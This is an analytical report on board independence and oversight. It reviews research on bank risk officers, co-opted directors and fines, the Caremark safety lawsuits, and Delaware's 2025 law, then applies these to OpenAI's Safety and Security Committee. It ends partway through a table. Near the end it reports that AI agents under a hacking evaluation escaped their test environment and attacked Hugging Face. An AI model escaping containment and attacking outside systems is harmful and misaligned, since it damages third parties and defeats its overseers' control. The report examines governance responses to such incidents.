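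The researchers' own explanation is that, once the crisis had begun, firms with more independent boards raised more money by selling new shares. This makes a bank safer but can be expensive for its existing shareholders. Suppose a bank owes its creditors 100, and its assets will be worth either 80 or 120, with equal probability. On average, the creditors can expect 90 and the shareholders 10. The bank then sells new shares for 10 and keeps the cash, so its assets will be worth either 90 or 130. The creditors can now expect 95, and all the shares together are worth 15. The new investors need shares worth the 10 they paid, which leaves 5 for the old shareholders. The old shareholders have therefore lost the 5 that the creditors gained.

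When firms in the sample announced share sales, their shares fell by 2.3% relative to the market over three days, and the cost of insuring their debt against default also fell slightly. Only 57 of the 296 firms raised money this way, but when Erkens and colleagues excluded them, the relation between board independence and share returns shrank by nearly three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

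That last test is weaker than it sounds, because the estimate without the 57 firms is too imprecise to rule out the original one. The firms that needed new capital were presumably among those in the most trouble, so leaving them out could weaken the relation regardless of what their boards did. Still, firms whose boards were more independent raised more capital even after the researchers adjusted for writedowns.

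If the explanation is right, the result is a good sign for safety, because independent directors may have accepted a loss for shareholders to make the firm safer. A bank's failure also hurts its depositors and borrowers, and often taxpayers. Firms that raised capital were somewhat less likely to disappear from the stock market during the crisis than firms with similar earlier returns that didn't, although the difference was significant only at the 10% level. But there is no sign that independent directors had stopped the risks from building up.

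### Risk officers and their standing

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 US bank holding companies both before and during the crisis. These companies, which are the parent companies of banks, held 78% of the assets of the US banking system at the end of 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli used public filings to build an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. The index covers whether one officer was responsible for risk across the whole bank, how important that officer was in the organization, and how well the board oversaw risk.

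They compared this index with tail risk, which is the average loss on the bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year:

$$\text{tail risk} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t\in W} r_t$$

Here $W$ is the set of worst days, $N$ is the number of them (about 13 a year), and $r_t$ is the return on day $t$. Unlike ordinary volatility, which also rises with unexpected gains, this measure counts only the days that could cause a bank to fail.

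From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk in the next. This relationship also held within individual banks over time. Banks with strong controls in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and higher share returns during the crisis. In normal years, strong controls had no relation to share returns, so a board that went by the share price would have seen little reason to pay for them.

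The argument for giving a risk officer authority is that traders and executives earn bonuses for taking risks that look profitable for years, so an officer who can measure those risks but can't refuse them won't change much. Ellul and Yerramilli cite research by Keys and colleagues that fits this argument. It found that mortgage lenders' loans defaulted less often when the risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' total pay.

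The directors' role is less clear. Banks with more independent boards had stronger risk management, so independent directors may reduce risk indirectly, by appointing and backing a powerful risk officer. Banks where more of the independent directors had worked in finance had weaker risk management. Ellul and Yerramilli think directors' financial experience substitutes for a strong risk department. Another possibility is that former bankers trust other bankers too readily. Erkens and colleagues adjusted for financial expertise and for whether the board had a risk committee, and neither explained their result.

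The evidence favors the risk officer's standing over either independence or expertise, though the index partly measures the board too. Cautious banks may also both take fewer risks and employ strong risk officers. In support of this explanation, the US banks with the highest tail risk in 1998, the year of the Russian financial crisis, had weaker risk management over the next decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. Further tests suggest that changes in a bank's appetite for risk can't account for the whole relation between risk management and risk. But Ellul and Yerramilli believe that caution and controls both matter and are very difficult to separate.

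Aebi (2012) reports that policy documents written after the crisis commonly recommended governance structures that would make risk a high priority. *Risk governance* studied US bank holding companies that adopted stricter standards after regulators intervened. It found that performance improved significantly at those with "risk appetite" practices, in which the board decides how much risk the bank should take. This suggests that giving directors a specific job helps, unless the better-run banks were the first to adopt the practices.

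### Fines at companies with co-opted boards

Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues (2021), in *Fiduciary duty or loyalty*, tested whether companies break more rules when more of their directors joined under the current chief executive. They used 5,571 annual observations of 696 US listed companies from 2001 to 2015. Their data on fines come from Violation Tracker, a database of penalties of at least $5,000 from more than 50 federal agencies. They estimated

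$$\ln(1+F_{t+1}) = \beta C_t + \dots$$

where $F_{t+1}$ is the company's total fines in the following year and $C_t$ is co-option. The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.88 and clearly significant. It was almost the same, 0.86, when they counted only co-opted directors who were formally independent.

The paper's headline figure is that one standard deviation more co-option leads to 4.3% more misconduct, or $323,000 in fines, but this rests on a mistake about logarithms. One standard deviation raises the logarithm of fines by 0.262, which is 4.3% of the average logarithm, not of the fines themselves. Taken literally, an increase of 0.262 means that fines are about 30% higher, but that estimate is also unreliable because many companies paid nothing in a given year. Going from no fine to the minimum of $5,000 raises the logarithm by 8.5, so the same result could mean that about three more companies in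 every hundred get a small fine each year. The number of penalties is probably a better guide, and it rises by only 2% to 3% with one standard deviation more co-option.

Zaman and colleagues also separated the fines by who suffered the harm, using the tenure-weighted form of co-option:

| Type of violation | Coefficient for amount of fines | Coefficient for number of fines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workplace | 0.740 | 0.060 |
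| Environment | 0.660 | 0.067 |
| Customers | 0.387 | 0.053 |
| Society (such as industrial accidents that harm the public, or bribery) | 0.200 | 0.010 |
| Shareholders | 0.020 | 0.001 |

The researchers conclude that co-opted directors are more likely to be involved in violations that bring mild punishment or little lasting damage to reputation. A simpler explanation is that some violations are more common than others. If very few companies receive a certain kind of fine, even a large proportional increase will produce a small coefficient. Customer violations are also not far behind workplace and environmental ones when measured by number of fines. Still, it matters that the relation extends beyond harm to shareholders, because most research on co-option concerns shareholders' losses.

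The comparison is mainly between different companies in the same industry, whereas Coles and colleagues compared each company with itself over time. A company with an aggressive culture might have both more fines and a more compliant board. Adjusting for the chief executive's time in office didn't weaken the result, and time in office alone had no relation to fines. This is reassuring because co-option was hard to separate from tenure in the research on dismissals.

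To test whether the relation is causal, Zaman and colleagues examined 42 sudden deaths of chief executives, including 17 after which co-option fell. At those 17 companies, the logarithm of fines fell by 1.1 between the three years before the death and the three years after, while it rose by 4.2 at matched companies where co-option had not fallen. The difference is significant at the 5% level, and they conclude that the relation is causal.

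There are several reasons to doubt this. Nearly four-fifths of the difference comes from the increase at the comparison companies, which is implausibly large. An increase of 4.2 would multiply an ordinary fine by about 65, so it probably reflects a few companies going from no fines to some. A death also removes the chief executive, who may have had more to do with the violations than the board did. And co-option should drop to roughly zero when a new chief executive takes over, yet it fell in only 17 of 42 cases. The study is reasonable evidence of a correlation but adds little evidence of causation.

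### Committees for social responsibility

A meta-analysis by Neville and colleagues found that independent audit committees are associated with less misconduct. Evidence on whether a committee in charge of worker or product safety reduces injuries, accidents or recalls would be more useful here, but none of the studies of banks and fines tests this. The closest measure is a control variable in Zaman and colleagues' regressions for whether the board had a corporate social responsibility committee, which about 18% of boards did.

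Companies with such a committee paid higher fines. The coefficient of 0.51 is about twice the effect of one standard deviation of co-option. Zaman and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that the committees may be symbolic or full of co-opted directors. It seems at least as likely that companies set them up because they were in a dangerous industry or had already been in trouble. In a smaller sample of companies whose co-option had stayed constant for two years, the relation was slightly negative and not significant. The variable also doesn't measure who sat on the committee, how often it met or whether it could stop anything, so even a committee that met once a year and had no power would count.

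### Blue Bell and Boeing

Lawsuits provide more detail about boards that had no process for overseeing safety. In early 2015, listeria bacteria contaminated ice cream made by the US company Blue Bell, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, shut every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. A shareholder sued the directors on the company's behalf. A lower court dismissed the food safety claim, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

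The *Caremark* duty, named after a 1996 case, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that keeps them informed about important risks, and then to monitor it. The system doesn't have to work well. JD Supra explains that the lower court thought the complaint only questioned the effectiveness of Blue Bell's reporting, which would not be a breach. The Supreme Court held that the complaint described no board-level system for food safety. The board had no committee for it, no regular process for managers to report on it and no schedule for discussing it. The company's nominal compliance with the government's food-safety rules didn't show that the directors themselves were monitoring anything.

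Food safety mattered so much to the court because Blue Bell made only ice cream. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the ruling as applying to issues "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation". According to Mondaq, the complaint also alleged that increasingly serious food safety problems had come to light before the outbreak, and that there was no record of the board ever discussing them.

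These were allegations. On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes they are true and decides only whether they would amount to a breach. *Caremark* claims are hard to plead and even harder to prove (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand*, 2019). The parties later settled, so no court decided whether Blue Bell's directors had breached their duty.

Shareholders brought a similar case against Boeing's directors after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021, Delaware's Court of Chancery let their *Caremark* claim proceed. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and didn't regularly discuss it. Managers sometimes mentioned safety in their reports, but the court didn't consider occasional reports at management's discretion to be an oversight system. The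 shareholders also alleged that the directors had ignored the warning from the first crash. This case also settled, and insurers paid the $237.5 million.

Boeing had already created a board committee for aerospace safety in 2019, after the second 737 MAX crash. Under the settlement, it also agreed to add a director with relevant safety experience and appoint an ombudsperson for employees' concerns. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The committee had evidently not solved Boeing's manufacturing problems, although nobody can say how many other problems it prevented.

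These cases are a selected sample, so they can't show whether boards without safety committees cause disasters. Such lawsuits normally follow a disaster that cost shareholders money, and a board can get the case dismissed by showing that it had a system for overseeing safety. Suppose 80 food companies have no safety committee and 20 have one, and 5% of each group suffers an outbreak. That makes four outbreaks at companies without a committee and one at a company with one. The four boards without a committee may face trial, while the fifth can point to its committee and get the case dismissed. Every board that faces trial then lacks a committee, even though the outbreak rate was the same in both groups.

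The cases also provide little evidence about formal independence. Blue Bell was privately held, so the exchanges' independence tests didn't apply to it. Boeing was listed, and nearly all its directors were formally independent, but they didn't set up a process for overseeing safety. The *Caremark* duty doesn't depend on directors' independence. A board can probably satisfy it with a committee that meets regularly, even if the committee hears mostly good news.

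### Time for another task

Even conscientious directors need time, and Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo (2026) argue in *Board Overload* that boards no longer have enough of it. Over two decades, lawmakers and regulators have told boards to oversee financial reporting, money laundering, banks' capital, data security and climate risk, among other things. Each requirement makes sense alone, but boards are no larger and meet no more often than they did before most of these duties existed.

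Drawing on interviews with directors and research on decision-making, Shapira and colleagues describe how overload affects both individual directors and the board as a whole. Directors receive hundreds of pages before a meeting, on subjects from geopolitics to AI, and start to rely on shortcuts or on what their colleagues think. The board also runs out of time for discussion, which the researchers consider the tighter limit. Boards are reluctant to drop anything that is legally required or in the news, so they may neglect less visible problems, including product safety and environmental risk.

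A new safety duty could therefore worsen oversight of something else, and could itself get very little attention. If a board has eight six-hour meetings a year and divides the time equally among 16 subjects, each subject gets three hours a year. That might be enough to review a pension plan, but it isn't enough to understand why engineers disagree about a flight-control system.

Committees can partly overcome this limit. Three directors who meet for four hours every month spend 48 hours a year on one subject, which is as much time as the full board in that example spends on everything. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin found that boards expanded their work in this way after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A board can therefore take on more work than its number of full meetings suggests, although the same directors may sit on several committees and have other jobs.

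Shapira and colleagues mainly recommend that regulators consider withdrawing some of these requirements. Regulators would instead tell companies how to behave and let them decide who inside the company is responsible. That would free directors' time, but it works only if regulators know what safe behavior is and can check for it. Shapira and colleagues also want courts to apply oversight duties only to risks above a high threshold of importance. Food safety at a company that sells only ice cream would presumably still qualify.

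## Case-by-case review and outside nomination as alternatives to fixed tests

A fixed test won't exclude a director who owes their seat to the chief executive, or one who never asks a question. To do better, someone could judge each director individually and take every tie into account, or someone other than management could choose the directors.

### Fixed rules and individual judgement

A fixed test is quick to apply and predictable. A company's lawyer can find out in an afternoon whether a director received more than $120,000, and a second lawyer would almost certainly get the same answer. Candidates know whether they qualify before they join, and a chief executive can't get an exception by arguing that a particular payment was harmless. But a company that knows which ties the test covers can use one that it doesn't cover, such as a gift to the director's charity.

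A case-by-case standard can cover any tie that might affect a director's judgement of a particular decision, as well as what the directors did. Hill and Nili describe two Delaware cases, Southern Peru (2011) and CBS (2021), in which committees of independent directors approved deals on terms that favored a controlling shareholder. The judges criticized one committee for letting that shareholder dictate the terms and the other for accepting limits on its own powers without protest, problems that no list of ties could have revealed.

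But case-by-case review is slow, and it usually happens only after the directors have voted and someone has sued. Judges also make mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 directors are too close to the chief executive to monitor him, and a judge classifies directors correctly 80% of the time. She will disqualify 16 of those 20, but also 16 of the other 80, so half the directors she disqualifies could have monitored him. A fixed test might disqualify only five of the 20, but everyone would know in advance who they were.

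### Oracle and Beam

Many large US companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's judges have had to decide which friendships and business ties compromise a director's independence. The best-known example is *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003). Shareholders had accused Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, and other directors of selling shares on inside information. The board appointed two new directors, both Stanford professors, to decide whether the company should pursue the claims. After investigating, the professors recommended dropping the claims.

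The judge, Leo Strine, held that the professors had not shown they were independent. One of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the two professors. Another was a Stanford alumnus and donor, and Ellison had given money to the university and discussed giving more. The professors had tenure, and Strine didn't accuse them of bad faith. But he thought people care about their colleagues and institutions as well as their income, so it was hard to be confident that the professors could be impartial. Both would probably have passed a stock exchange's independence test.

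The shareholders' claims therefore continued, and in 2004 Strine ruled for the defendants. The professors may well have been right about the merits, but Strine, who didn't have their ties, reached the same conclusion only after another year and a half of litigation.

In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), the Delaware Supreme Court considered whether directors of Martha Stewart's company could fairly decide whether to sue her. The court held that moving in the same social circles and having business relationships weren't enough, on their own, to cast doubt on the directors' independence. Stewart's 94% share of the votes wasn't enough either.

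The two results differ partly because the burden of proof differed. The professors had to show that they were independent, whereas the shareholder in Beam had to give specific reasons to doubt the directors. If a judge is unsure whether a friendship matters, the directors lose when the burden is theirs and win when it is the shareholder's. A case-by-case standard can therefore be strict or lenient depending on who bears the burden, even if the same ties count.

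Later judges did count some strong ties against a director's independence. *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (Bebchuk and Hamdani, 2017) lists cases in which directors were found not independent because they co-owned a private plane with a controlling shareholder or did paid consulting work for one. Another director was found not independent because he had been the controlling shareholder's close friend for half a century and worked for a company the shareholder influenced.

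### The 2025 amendment

In March 2025, Delaware gave the exchanges' fixed tests more weight in these cases. Senate Bill 21, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), covers deals in which a director, an executive or a controlling shareholder has a personal interest. If a listed company's board has found that a director meets the exchange's criteria, a court must presume the director is disinterested in any deal he or she isn't a party to.

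This presumption is "heightened", and a shareholder can overcome it only with "substantial and particularized facts". The facts must show that the director has a material interest in the deal, or a material relationship with someone who does. A material relationship can be "familial, financial, professional, employment, or other", if one would reasonably expect it to impair the director's objectivity. Friendship can therefore still count, but a director who passes the fixed test is now presumed independent at the outset.

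Under another clause, nomination or election by someone with an interest in the deal is not "of itself" evidence against a director's independence, so a judge can't treat co-option alone as a reason for doubt. Delaware's courts had already said much the same in 1984.

If a company has a controlling shareholder, the board must apply the exchange's criteria as if that shareholder were the company. The Delaware General Assembly added this requirement, which was not in an earlier draft. No equivalent requirement covers a powerful chief executive who owns few shares. For example, if a director's firm does most of its business with the chief executive's private company, the exchange's payment limits don't apply, because they cover only payments from the listed company.

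The presumption matters most because of the new safe harbors, which protect certain deals from lawsuits. A deal with a controlling shareholder qualifies if a committee of at least two directors has the power to reject it, knows the material facts, and approves it in good faith and without gross negligence. The board must have judged every committee member disinterested. Approval by the other shareholders can replace the committee's approval, unless the controlling shareholder is taking the company private, in which case the deal needs both.

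### Arguments for and against

Supporters mainly wanted predictability. The governor said the bill would ensure "clarity and predictability", according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Enacts Sweeping Corporate Law Amendments*. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) adds that many people saw the bill as an attempt to win back companies considering leaving Delaware. In *New Day, New Rules*, Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello (2026) argue that companies previously had to plan deals around hundreds of court decisions and often faced expensive, needless lawsuits. They work at Skadden, a law firm that defends many companies, but the problem they describe is real. A board can't choose a reliable committee if it doesn't know which friendships a judge will count three years later.

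According to Barton's *Delaware law changes parameters for transactions* (2025), the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected that boards generally judge independence from directors' own answers to questionnaires and could therefore miss undisclosed conflicts. On the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance, Bebchuk and another legal scholar, Kobi Kastiel, objected that a controlling shareholder can now get most deals approved by two independent directors he selected for the purpose.

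The same act makes it harder to find the facts that would overcome the presumption. Shareholders can inspect minutes, board papers and the independence questionnaires, but these rarely describe a friendship. To see emails, shareholders must show a "compelling need" by "clear and convincing evidence". A shareholder who needs detailed facts to challenge a director's independence may therefore have to rely largely on what that director chose to write down.

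The research on boards also gives little support for such a strong presumption, because in several studies, ties that the test omits predicted pay or dissent. The presumption may still be worth having if it prevents enough bad lawsuits, but that would not show that these directors monitor management.

### The constitutional challenge and the first rulings

In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the safe harbors on February 27, 2026. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the court rejected arguments that the legislature had unlawfully taken power from the Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about Delaware companies, and that the new law couldn't remove claims that had arisen before it passed. The court did not decide whether exchange tests are a good guide to independence.

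In *Ayers v. Foley*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) gave the first ruling on the presumption. Fidelity National Financial, an insurance company, had awarded shares worth $50 million to its founder and chair, William Foley. To sue on the company's behalf, a shareholder had to cast doubt on six of its eleven directors. Foley counted as one, and the shareholder conceded that five others were independent, so he had to cast doubt on all five who remained.

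Three of those five sat on the boards of other companies that Foley led. They also owned small stakes in the business that held his professional hockey team, and two of them had invested with him in European soccer teams. Will held that this wasn't enough, because the shareholder hadn't shown that the investments gave Foley any power over the directors, or that the fees from his other companies mattered to them when they were already successful.

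It isn't clear that the amendment changed the result. Will wrote that the argument about sports teams failed even under the older pleading standard, and she relied on Beam and other earlier cases. But she also held that the presumption applies beyond the safe harbors, including when a court decides whether a shareholder may sue on the company's behalf. The amendment's effect should be clearer in a case where a director's ties are stronger.

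The negotiations also show how much can depend on the directors' attitude. Foley first asked for $60 million. Two directors, one of them a co-investor in the hockey team, found that $44 million was in line with market data, but the final award was $50 million. Will treated the $10 million reduction as a sign of proper negotiation, but one could also say the directors paid $6 million more than their own benchmark.

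The presumption didn't cover the directors' decision on their own pay, because they were parties to it, and the claim against those who approved the pay survived. The company had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Nevada despite the new law, eleven weeks after the governor signed it.

A second ruling, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Dodiya v. Franklin* (2026), showed a limit to the protection. A shareholder challenged a merger involving the food company Whole Earth Brands, and the court refused to apply the safe harbor at that stage because the complaint described a "striking breakdown in corporate governance". Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* concludes that a board loses the protection if its process is grossly negligent or its disclosures are materially inaccurate. A judge can therefore examine what directors did even if they pass the fixed test. Most of the directors in *Dodiya*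 nevertheless left the case without liability because the company's charter protected them, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026).

### Letting investors choose some directors

Bebchuk and Hamdani think both fixed tests and case-by-case review miss the main problem at companies with a controlling shareholder. A director with no other tie to that shareholder still depends on him to keep the seat. In one case they cite, Dole Food's controlling shareholder and one of his executives forced out a director who had opposed the shareholder's offer for the company's shares. Most controlling shareholders don't need to make threats, because directors know the shareholder decides whether they stay.

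A June 2026 ECGI roundtable in Singapore similarly concluded that most Asian countries had widened the definition of independence to cover ties to controlling shareholders but had not changed who appoints or removes directors.

Bebchuk and Hamdani propose "enhanced-independence" directors, whom the other investors would help to choose. Investors could have no say, a veto or the sole power to decide, and this could differ for a director's first appointment, re-election and removal. That makes 27 possible systems. Their article compares several that existed in 2017 with an old rule of the American Stock Exchange (AMEX):

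| Decision | Controlling shareholder decides | Other investors have a veto | Other investors decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First appointment | United States | United Kingdom, Israel | Italy, AMEX |
| Re-election | United States | United Kingdom | Israel, AMEX |
| Removal | United States, United Kingdom, Italy | Israel | AMEX |

A veto normally takes the form of a second vote. If one shareholder has 60% of the votes, a candidate needs a majority of all the votes and also a majority of the remaining 40%. Investors with just over 20% of the total can then block the candidate, but they can't appoint anyone whom the controlling shareholder opposes.

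Bebchuk and Hamdani argue for giving other investors more power at re-election. The controlling shareholder and the other investors would both have to approve a new director, but the other investors alone would decide whether to re-elect her, and the controlling shareholder couldn't remove her without their consent. He could reject someone unsuitable at the start, but she would have little reason to please him afterwards. Bebchuk and Hamdani recommend at least two such directors, though never a majority, with a decisive role only where his interests conflict with those of other investors.

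"Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders" proposed that Delaware's courts defer to directors' approval of a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder only when the approval came from "enhanced-independence" directors, whose election or retention public investors can influence. Senate Bill 21 did nearly the opposite. Approval by a committee can now protect such a deal in court even if the controlling shareholder chose all the committee's members.

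### Evidence from Italy and Israel

In Italy, shareholders may propose their own list of board candidates if they hold a minimum stake, which can't be set above 2.5%. At least one director must come from the minority list with the most votes. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite a 2013 study that found minority lists in only 40% of elections. They also cite research by Marchetti and colleagues on how the system affects boardroom dissent.

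Israeli companies must have at least two "external directors", who serve three-year terms for at most nine years. Investors can veto a candidate, and they can re-elect a serving director over the controlling shareholder's objection. But Hamdani and Yafeh found that institutional investors in Israel didn't vote on directors even when they had a veto, so directors had little reason to worry about them.

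Bebchuk and Hamdani helped design the Israeli reforms, so they aren't neutral judges of them. Their article doesn't estimate how the Italian or Israeli system affected company value or related-party deals (deals between a company and its controlling shareholder or that shareholder's other businesses). The evidence they cite on these outcomes is about ordinary independent directors. Research on Korea, Taiwan, India and China suggests that appointing such directors at controlled companies can raise share values. In one Chinese study, companies with a high percentage of independent directors manipulated prices less in sales to related businesses.

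Those findings slightly weaken the case for a new kind of director, because they suggest that directors can do some good even when the controlling shareholder can remove them. They don't show whether directors accountable to other investors would do more.

Some indirect evidence suggests that directors nominated by outside investors would monitor management more closely. Jiang and colleagues found that independent directors in China dissented less when the largest shareholder had a bigger stake. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite a study by Agrawal and Nasser, which found that chief executives tended to earn less, and their jobs depended more on performance, at companies with a large shareholder on the board. But a director elected by thousands of scattered investors may be less determined than one who represents an owner with a lot of money at stake.

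### Divided boards, missing information and nominators' interests

One objection is that directors who need outside investors' votes may cause more arguments in board meetings. Bebchuk and Hamdani reply that harmony has little value when a controlling shareholder wants to buy something from the company at a low price. Their reply is fair for such deals, but the same directors also attend meetings about other business, where harmony may matter more.

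Getting information to these directors is a harder problem. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive tells a strict board less, and he has even more reason to be careful with a director his opponents chose. The real discussions might happen privately before the meeting. Bebchuk and Hamdani accept that a controlling shareholder may try to sideline these directors, and they propose giving them a veto over conflicted deals. A veto gives a director bargaining power, but she still has to know what is wrong with the deal. Delaware law helps a little, provided she knows what to ask for. A director can demand company records for purposes related to the job, and if the company refuses, it must prove that her purpose is improper.

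Investors may also leave their new powers unused, as the Israeli evidence suggests. Bebchuk and Hamdani answer that even a rarely used power can deter a controlling shareholder from the worst abuses. They consider investor passivity a minor concern in the United States, where activist funds and proxy advisers can organize opposition.

Nominators may have aims of their own too. A fund with 8% of the shares might nominate someone who will obstruct the board until the controlling shareholder buys the fund out at a high price. Requiring most of the other investors to support the candidate makes this less likely, because they would bear some of the cost. The rules could also require the director to be independent of the fund, but that would exclude the kind of shareholder representative in Agrawal and Nasser's study.

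Even a nominator who behaves well gives directors a reason to protect only certain people. Directors who answer to investors should be good at stopping a deal that takes money from investors. They have much less reason to stop a profitable decision that endangers customers or the public, so a committee meant to protect those people would need a nominator who shares their interests.

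## Applying the evidence to safety committees at AI developers

OpenAI has a board committee whose job is to protect the public from the company's products. It is too early to say how well the committee works, but public records show who sits on it, when they joined and some of what they have done. OpenAI's directors have also dismissed a chief executive, and most of those who did so lost their seats.

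### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Three of the four, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work for OpenAI. The fourth, Ilya Sutskever, did, as did the other two directors, Altman and Greg Brockman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to resign, and within five days of the dismissal OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him.

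Only one of the six directors, Toner, had joined the board since Altman became chief executive in 2019, so the research on co-option would have suggested that this board was likely to act. But Toner also voted to dismiss him, so the date she joined didn't predict her vote. Formal independence wasn't enough for the dismissal either, because the outsiders were only half the board and needed an employee's vote.

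Altman's return to OpenAI after his removal fits Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model. He was in a strong position because most of the staff might have left with him, and he returned under a different board. His removal and return also set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

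The committee, which OpenAI (2024) announced on May 28, 2024, could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first members were Bret Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. As chief executive, Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions, which almost any independence test would have prevented. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. In August OpenAI (2024) added Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

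By September 2024 Altman had left the committee and Kolter chaired it. The committee also gained the power to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, as Fortune (2024) reported. The fifth current member, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. The nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors choose new directors themselves. Altman has been a director again since March 2024.

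In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) give much the same terms for safety:

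- The committee stays part of the nonprofit and doesn't move to the company.
- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives whatever its directors regularly receive.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

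California's version also promises a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, according to Fortune (2025).

The independence standard in the California agreement doesn't cover the Safety and Security Committee. It applies to a majority of the company's board and to every member of the company's audit, pay and nominating committees. These directors can't be employees or managers, and they can't have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides whether they meet the second condition. For the Safety and Security Committee, the nearest equivalent is the rule that its chair can't sit on the company's board. Three of the committee's five members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, sit on both boards, so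 they help to run the company whose releases they review.

OpenAI also promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Two bank chief executives joined in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*), but both serve on both boards. Christiano comes closer to meeting the promise, because the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment seems to satisfy Delaware's wording, but California's requires one more "current" director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

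### The committee's record

The best evidence that the committee monitors OpenAI is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticized the restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that many more times a model had been delayed while the committee waited for information it had requested. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

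The Israeli board minutes showed a similar pattern, with many more requests for information than refusals. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the details of the delays aren't public, so each one could have been anything from a short wait for a missing test result to a long fight over a dangerous model. Still, his testimony is some evidence against the view of Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business.

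The committee faced a harder test in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Some escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". A week passed before OpenAI realized its own models were behind the attack. Not For Private Gain could not tell whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

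The power to halt a release would not have prevented this attack, because it happened during an internal test. The committee's formal remit also covers model development, but OpenAI hasn't published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders don't know which internal decisions need the committee's approval.

In August OpenAI paused some training and testing of its next model, Astra, which was close to a critical level of hacking ability. Not For Private Gain describes the pause as the company's decision and doesn't mention the safety committee. The committee may have insisted on the pause in private, as the Israeli directors did when they eased out a failing chief executive, but there is no public evidence that it did.

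In November California sued OpenAI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, but they come from the office that accepted OpenAI's commitments a year earlier.

### The White House accord and other developers

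On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company is expected to designate an independent board committee to oversee its safety controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the committee would receive reports from an internal team and an outside auditor, and make sure the company fixed the problems they found.

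Neither article reports a definition of "independent", nor does *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), so the companies seem free to choose their own. State law may not help much. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework, but it doesn't appear to control who sits on board committees. An independence test would therefore matter under that law only if the developer had put one in its framework.

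Stock exchange rules also leave a gap, because they require three board committees to be fully independent and a safety committee isn't one of them. If OpenAI sells shares to the public, the exchange's independence test will apply to the company's directors, but the Safety and Security Committee will still belong to the unlisted nonprofit. The company may not need a majority of independent directors, because exchanges waive that requirement when one owner controls the election of directors.

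The biggest difference between developers is in who chooses the board:

| Developer | Signed the accord? | Who has the most say over board seats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes | The nonprofit's directors, who also choose their own successors |
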